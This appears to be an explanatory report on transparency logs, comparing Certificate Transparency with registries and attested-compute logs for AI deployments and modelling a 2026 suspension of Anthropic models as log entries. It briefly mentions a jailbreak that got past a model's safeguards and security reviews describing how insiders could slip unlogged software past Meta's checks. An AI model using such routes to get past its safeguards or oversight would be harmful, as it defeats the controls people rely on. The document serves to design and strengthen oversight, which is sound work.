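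Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of the extra signatures by combining issuance with logging. According to transparency.dev, the authority places each certificate request in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the top of the tree, covering every entry below it. The website then shows the browser a proof that its entry is in the tree. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, about a quarter the size of one ML-DSA signature.

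A browser doesn't need the authority's signature during the connection if its maker has already sent it recent top hashes, just as makers push revocation lists. According to InfoQ (2025), the exchange then contains only one signature, one public key and one proof.

This design makes logging mandatory, because a certificate that is not in the tree has no proof. However, the authority runs its own log, so it has the motive and the means to show different trees to different people. Other organizations therefore check the tree and sign it too. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple will require three such "cosignatures" and limit the certificates' lifetime to seven days.

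Google plans to begin with companies that have experience running CT logs, and later to create a separate list of trusted authorities for the new certificates, according to SecurityBrief. Cloudflare has set up its own certificate authority, which has applied to four root programs (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). The newsletter Feisty Duck calls the new system a massive effort and points out that the web will have two systems for issuing certificates, each needing maintenance.

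### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The existing signatures may become insecure before quantum computers arrive. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

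The companies' statement does not include the names of the affected algorithms, the methods, or whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both. The companies also did not mention certificates or CT logs. They said the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected. One of those standards builds signatures entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256, which today's logs use. That suggests the Merkle trees themselves are safe, although the companies did not say so directly.

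The security of the logs' signatures is less certain. A timestamp from May 2026, quoted in the discussion of frozen lists, uses ECDSA. If someone could forge signatures from one certificate authority and two logs, they could make a certificate that browsers would accept and no monitor would see. They could then repeat the DigiNotar attack without breaking into a certificate authority.

Two days before the joint statement, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a widely used form of ECDSA. Google cited "increased urgency" but did not say that anyone could break P-256, so the announcement doesn't show which algorithms the two AI companies meant. It also sets no deadline for replacing the logs' keys. Replacing the authorities' keys first makes sense, because a forged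 timestamp is useless without a certificate to attach it to. But until the logs replace theirs too, an attacker who could forge timestamps and had broken into an authority could keep forged certificates out of the public record.

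## Public logs of AI deployments

Certificate Transparency works because browsers refuse certificates that arrive without evidence of logging. Governments and companies keep public records of AI models too, but almost nobody refuses a model because its record is missing. Several arrangements called "transparency" protect the public to very different degrees. In a registry, developers fill in a form about their models, and whoever runs the database can change the entries later. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes to past entries. A gating log is a tamper-evident log backed by someone who refuses anything not recorded in it.

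### Registries, tamper-evident logs and gates

The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission runs and providers fill in. An entry includes the system's trade name and purpose, the expiry date of any certificate, and whether the provider has recalled the system. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Most registration duties start in December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules take effect. Heron, the imaginary prescription checker, would probably not appear, because the database leaves out systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

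The Act forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the database. The database therefore restricts use only when an official checks it. The rule also doesn't cover systems marked as recalled, because they still have an entry.

China's internet regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services that have completed its filing process. An app built on one of these services must display the model's name and filing number, which app stores can check. Apple had already removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, saying such services needed a license.

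California requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report on their own websites when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. They may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. A developer could later edit the page, and only someone with a saved copy could prove the change.

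*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries where developers would have to register models before deploying them publicly. Each entry would cover, among other things, the model's size, training data, computing power, test results and security. Registration would not be a license, but it would restrict deployment because businesses would have to verify that any frontier model they use is registered. The registries would be "pragmatically confidential", however, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether officials had altered an entry.

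Sigstore, the signing service that Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted for AI models, keeps a public log of who signed which files and when. Nobody can change the log without being detected. But most people who download models don't check for a signature.

| Record | Who writes the entries | How outsiders could detect an altered entry | Who refuses what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers | By keeping copies | Public authorities |
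| China's filing lists | Regulator | By keeping copies | Regulator and app stores |
| California's reports | Developers | By keeping copies | Nobody |
| 2024 registry proposal | Developers | Perhaps not at all | Businesses that use the models |
| Sigstore | Whoever signs the model | By checking the log's proofs | Nobody, unless a user chooses to |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | By checking the log's proofs | Users' devices |

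### How Apple's devices refuse unlogged servers

Private Cloud Compute is the closest working equivalent of Certificate Transparency for AI. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device checks the server before sending anything:

1. Apple publishes a hash of each software release in an append-only log.
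2. Each server's hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running.
3. The device compares that evidence with the releases in the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.

A server running unlogged software receives nothing it can read, so the check fails closed. Browser makers hesitated to make revocation checks fail closed because users would have lost access to websites. If Apple's check fails, the user loses one AI feature, and Apple can fix most causes of failure itself because it controls the servers, the log and the device.

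Apple promises to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. Researchers can then compare it with the logged hash and look for flaws. They can also run a slightly modified version on a Mac, and Apple pays for important findings.

Apple designed the log to protect privacy. It can expose a release that secretly stores users' messages, because that change would be in the software. It does not record whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities, who approved it or which uses they approved. If Apple logged a harmful model, the devices would accept it.

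Apple also decides which software its devices trust. On the web, certificate authorities and browser makers share that power. A regulator could not revoke a release through this log unless Apple agreed to have its devices check the regulator's decisions as well.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to computers in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, the evidence must rely on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview. The expansion is encouraging for AI regulation because it involves enforcing a gate on another company's machines.

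### What Meta and Google log

Meta built a similar service to summarize WhatsApp messages and perform other AI tasks without letting its staff read the messages. Its log belongs to an outside company, Cloudflare. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the log covers software, AI models, the models' standing instructions, approved servers and revocation lists. Researchers can inspect the software, but Meta keeps the models and instructions private and logs only their hashes.

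Log entries can be revoked, and they also expire, after some weeks for the base software and some months for a model. Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. The server must send a current list along with the evidence of what it is running, and the phone refuses the connection if the list has expired or includes any of that software.

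This is essentially Must-Staple, which failed on the web because most browsers ignored it. It can work for WhatsApp because Meta writes the software at both ends. Someone who controlled a server could keep presenting an old list for at most a day after a revocation.

Two security firms reviewed the design before its launch and found weaknesses in the gate. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found that phones accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored. They also found that the service started even when the server's own check of a model against the log failed. Log entries did not expire at the time, and Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, warned that an attacker could therefore have used an old version with known flaws indefinitely. Meta fixed all of these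 problems, but they show that a gate can easily fail open even when its log is accurate.

Meta's log is also a simple list rather than a Merkle tree like those used in Certificate Transparency, so outsiders have no mathematical proof that Cloudflare has not changed past entries. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users have to trust Meta and Cloudflare not to collude.

As of November 2025, Google's service kept a public record of its server software but did not use that record to decide which servers to trust. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google publishes hashes of the software before it handles any requests. But Google gives a server a secret key when the server matches Google's internal reference values, and the user's device trusts servers that hold the key. A mistake or a dishonest change in those values could therefore lead the device to trust a server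 running unlogged software. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence in later releases.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model

The case for an AI deployment log usually starts from the success of Certificate Transparency, which depended on four conditions:

1. A few browser makers could refuse unlogged certificates on behalf of nearly all users.
2. Software could check the evidence of logging.
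3. Domain owners had a reason to watch the logs and could recognize a false entry.
4. Logging cost the issuers little.

Cloud platforms come closest to having the browser makers' power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5, and each could refuse to offer models that have no log entry. But Anthropic also sold access to Fable 5 directly, and the platforms would sometimes be deciding whether to offer their own models.

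App stores reach almost every phone, but an app usually gets its answers from its maker's servers, where the maker can change the model after the store has approved the app. A phone could detect the change only if the server proved what it was running, as Apple's servers do.

Public buyers control a smaller share of the market but have fewer conflicts of interest. A group of public hospitals could set its gateway to refuse any session with a model whose authorization is suspended or missing from the log. Insurers can't block a session, but they could refuse to pay for harm from a session that had no valid log entry, which would give the hospitals a reason to keep the check on.

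None of these buyers, platforms or insurers can refuse a model for nearly everyone. A log could still start with one group, just as Chrome first required logging only for certificates that displayed a company's name. Public hospitals would be a good first group because they can fall back on pharmacists while the log's early faults are being found.

### What software can check and who would watch

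Software could check much of an AI authorization. It can verify the issuer's signature, check the hash of a weights file, and check whether a suspension is in force. It can't confirm that a pharmacist is supervising Heron, as its authorization might require. For a hosted model, software also needs remote attestation to confirm which model is answering.

Monitoring a log of AI authorizations would be harder than monitoring a log of certificates. A domain owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can easily recognize a forged one. Anthropic could recognize a false authorization for one of its models just as easily, and its competitors would have a commercial reason to report an unlogged model. But if a testing body mistakenly approves a dangerous model, the log entry is genuine and looks like any other, so someone has to test the model to discover the mistake.

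Researchers could do this work if they had access and money. Hess and colleagues spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing Meta's service, and Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days, for a total of about 175 working days. Meta releases new base software every week. Checking one week's changes takes much less time than a full review, but volunteers are unlikely to do it every week for every developer. A public log would probably need monitors paid by the authority or through fees on developers.

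The log would need little storage. If 10,000 models each produced a six-kilobyte entry every day, it would grow by 60 megabytes a day. Google's certificate logs were growing by 28 gigabytes a day in 2018, more than 400 times as much. Establishing the facts in each entry would take more work than storing them.

McKernon and colleagues would limit that expense by asking mainly for information that developers already have, and having them confirm or update it twice a year. Updates twice a year may be enough for a description of training data, but a suspension can start and end within weeks. The authority should therefore publish a separate entry for each change of status as it makes the decision.

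The comparison with certificates is strongest for decisions to authorize or suspend a deployment. A signed record of such a decision is easy to publish and easy for software to read, and the developer has a strong incentive to notice mistakes in it. The case for logging a model's safety is much weaker, because an entry can record a test result but can't show that the test was sound.

### The June suspension as four log entries

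The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what such a log would contain. Each entry needs the issuer, the model, the scope of the decision, its legal basis, a reason and a time. The Commerce Department did not use reason codes like those for web certificates, so the codes in the table are invented. The last row lists what the public did not know.

| Field | Grant | Suspension | Partial return | Lifting |
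|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (2026) | 9 June, at launch | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | 26 June | 30 June |
| Issuer | None | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department |
| Model identifier | None | "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and "Claude Fable 5 Model" | "Claude Mythos 5 Model" | Both models |
| Scope | None | No access for foreign nationals without a license | Access for listed organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | License no longer required |
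| Legal basis | None | 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | Exemption from the 12 June order | Withdrawal of the 12 June order |
| Reason code | None | DIVERSION-RISK | PARTIAL-REMEDY | RISK-REASSESSED |
| Secret | What officials had told Anthropic before launch | The order, until 16 June; the evidence | The organizations' names; what Anthropic had to do | The department's evaluation; any conditions |

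The first column is nearly empty because the law required no permission. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had approved the release, but neither side published a record of any approval. If the department had logged an approval, even an informal one, it would have had to explain on 12 June what had changed in three days.

To fill in the reason code, the department would have had to choose between DIVERSION-RISK, for the danger in its letter (diversion to foreign military intelligence), and SAFEGUARD-BYPASS, for the jailbreak officials described to reporters. Either code would have given Anthropic a better idea of what it needed to fix. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the government described its evidence only verbally.

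The log entry for the partial return would have been the hardest for software to use. Mayer Brown notes that the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A cloud platform could not have applied that exemption without the list of partners.

After the department lifted the license requirement for both models, Anthropic still planned to "coordinate with the government" before giving Mythos 5 to more partners, according to the statement reproduced by MLex (2026). Even a complete record, with a legally correct entry reading "lifted", would not have shown that officials still had some influence over who got the model.

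A public entry would have helped most on the first night. Customers could have verified the order immediately. Instead, they had to rely on Anthropic's account and an official's confirmation that the department had sent a letter, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have read the entry without waiting for Anthropic to contact them, although the order would still have bound only Anthropic.

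A usable format needs a few more fields than the table has. Each entry should give the product's name and configuration, and the weights' hash if the decision applies to the weights. It should record both when the decision took effect and when it entered the log, so that an authority can't backdate an order. If an entry changes an earlier one, it should include that entry's number. Software could then determine that the June 26 exemption covered Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 suspended.

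### Publishing a hash now and the text later

Officials often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers use it, and a developer's test results may contain trade secrets. But when the evidence is secret, outsiders can't check whether a decision was justified, or whether officials invented a better justification afterward.

An authority could reduce this conflict by publishing a hash of its evidence on the day it acts and the evidence itself later. It would combine the text *m* with a long random number *r* and publish

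*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is a hash function. When the text is safe to release, the authority publishes *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c* to check that the text has not changed.

The random number *r* prevents outsiders from guessing the secret. If the secret were one of 20 reason codes and were hashed without *r*, an outsider could hash all 20 and see which result matched the log. A 256-bit *r* creates far too many combinations to try.

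The same method could have protected the list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5. The department could have hashed each name with its own random number and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree. An approved organization could then have proved to a cloud platform that it was on the list without revealing the other names. For a list of 100 organizations, the proof would take seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

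A hash does not show that the evidence is true or complete. A careless or dishonest official could log several versions of a justification and later reveal the most convenient one, so the rules should allow only one sealed file for each order. A hash also does not force anyone to reveal the text, so the law would have to set a date for revealing it and have someone independent, such as a court or an inspector general, keep a copy.

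How long to delay publication depends on the secret. For security flaws, Apple's 90-day limit for publishing software is a reasonable model. By 10 September, 90 days after the June order, Anthropic had deployed a classifier against the jailbreak and publicly described the basic technique, so little would have been left to protect.

Classified benchmarks are harder to log publicly. Under the June executive order, a secret test of cyber capabilities helps determine which models the government treats as "covered". If officials published the questions, developers could train their models to pass or fail them. But officials could log a hash of each version of the test before using it, and a reviewer with security clearance could confirm that every developer was given the same version. After retiring a version, officials could publish its questions, except for any that would help an attacker.

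The threshold for government action may not need to be secret. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, the Commerce Department could publish a control based on those features under an existing category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know the limit before they reached it. But the department would have less freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers, so it would probably still want the power to issue individual orders.

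California already has most of what it needs to handle trade secrets. If a developer had to publish a hash of its full transparency report alongside the redacted version, the state could later check that the unredacted copy the developer had kept was the original.

The hash has to cover everything that affects how the system works. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's hash for a folder of private files covered their contents but not their names. By renaming files, an insider could have made the server load a planted file as the AI model while the logged hash still matched. Meta had not changed this by the end of the review, but said that other controls limited the risk.

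Even a sealed log entry, if it names the developer, reveals that the developer is under a secret order. Investors may then sell the developer's shares, and attackers may start looking for the flaw. Leaving out the name would reduce the harm and still let the public count the secret orders in force. Entries without names would be useful under the FRONTIER Act, whose July text would let the Secretary of Commerce keep provisional orders unpublished for up to 45 days.

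### Models used only inside the company

A deployment log covers models that developers offer to other people. No customer or cloud marketplace can refuse a new model that a company uses only for its own research. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose requires registration before public deployment, so a developer could use a model internally for months without registering it.

California addresses part of this gap. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. A developer could also start using a model and replace it between two summaries.

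A stricter rule could require a log entry, sealed if necessary, before a developer gives its staff general access to a new model. The software that assigns work to the developer's computers could block weights whose hash was not in the log. But the developer controls that software and could turn off the check, so inspectors would still have to compare the log with records of electricity use and computing jobs.

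Training also produces many intermediate versions of a model, and logging all of them would make the important ones hard to find. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep information up to date only for the most capable model on each measure. This would keep the registry short, but a slightly weaker version with its safeguards removed might never appear in it.

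### Entries that are true but uninformative

An accurate log entry can still mislead readers. Between 1 July and the release of Fable 5.1 in September, a log could have correctly listed "Fable 5, available". In that time, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more permissive one, and the fallback model also changed. A hospital or researcher who read only the product name and status would not have known about either change.

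Logged hashes can also fail to help reviewers spot a malicious program. Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer could have slipped a weakened startup program into a legitimate update. The program would check only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash before loading other software. Ordinary computers can find a malicious file that matches four bytes, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts, but not one that matches all 32. The weakened program would have had a genuine log entry and passed normal tests. Reviewers would have had little chance of noticing it because they couldn't rebuild the program from public source code and compare the results. Meta has since automated its builds to make such a substitution harder.

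More fields will not solve this problem if developers can fill them with vague phrases such as "appropriate safeguards". The most useful additions would be facts that someone can contradict: the configuration tested, the test used, its date, and the developer's changes since then. If a researcher found a change to a classifier that the developer had not listed, the researcher would have evidence of a false entry, and the authority would have a specific reason to suspend the model.
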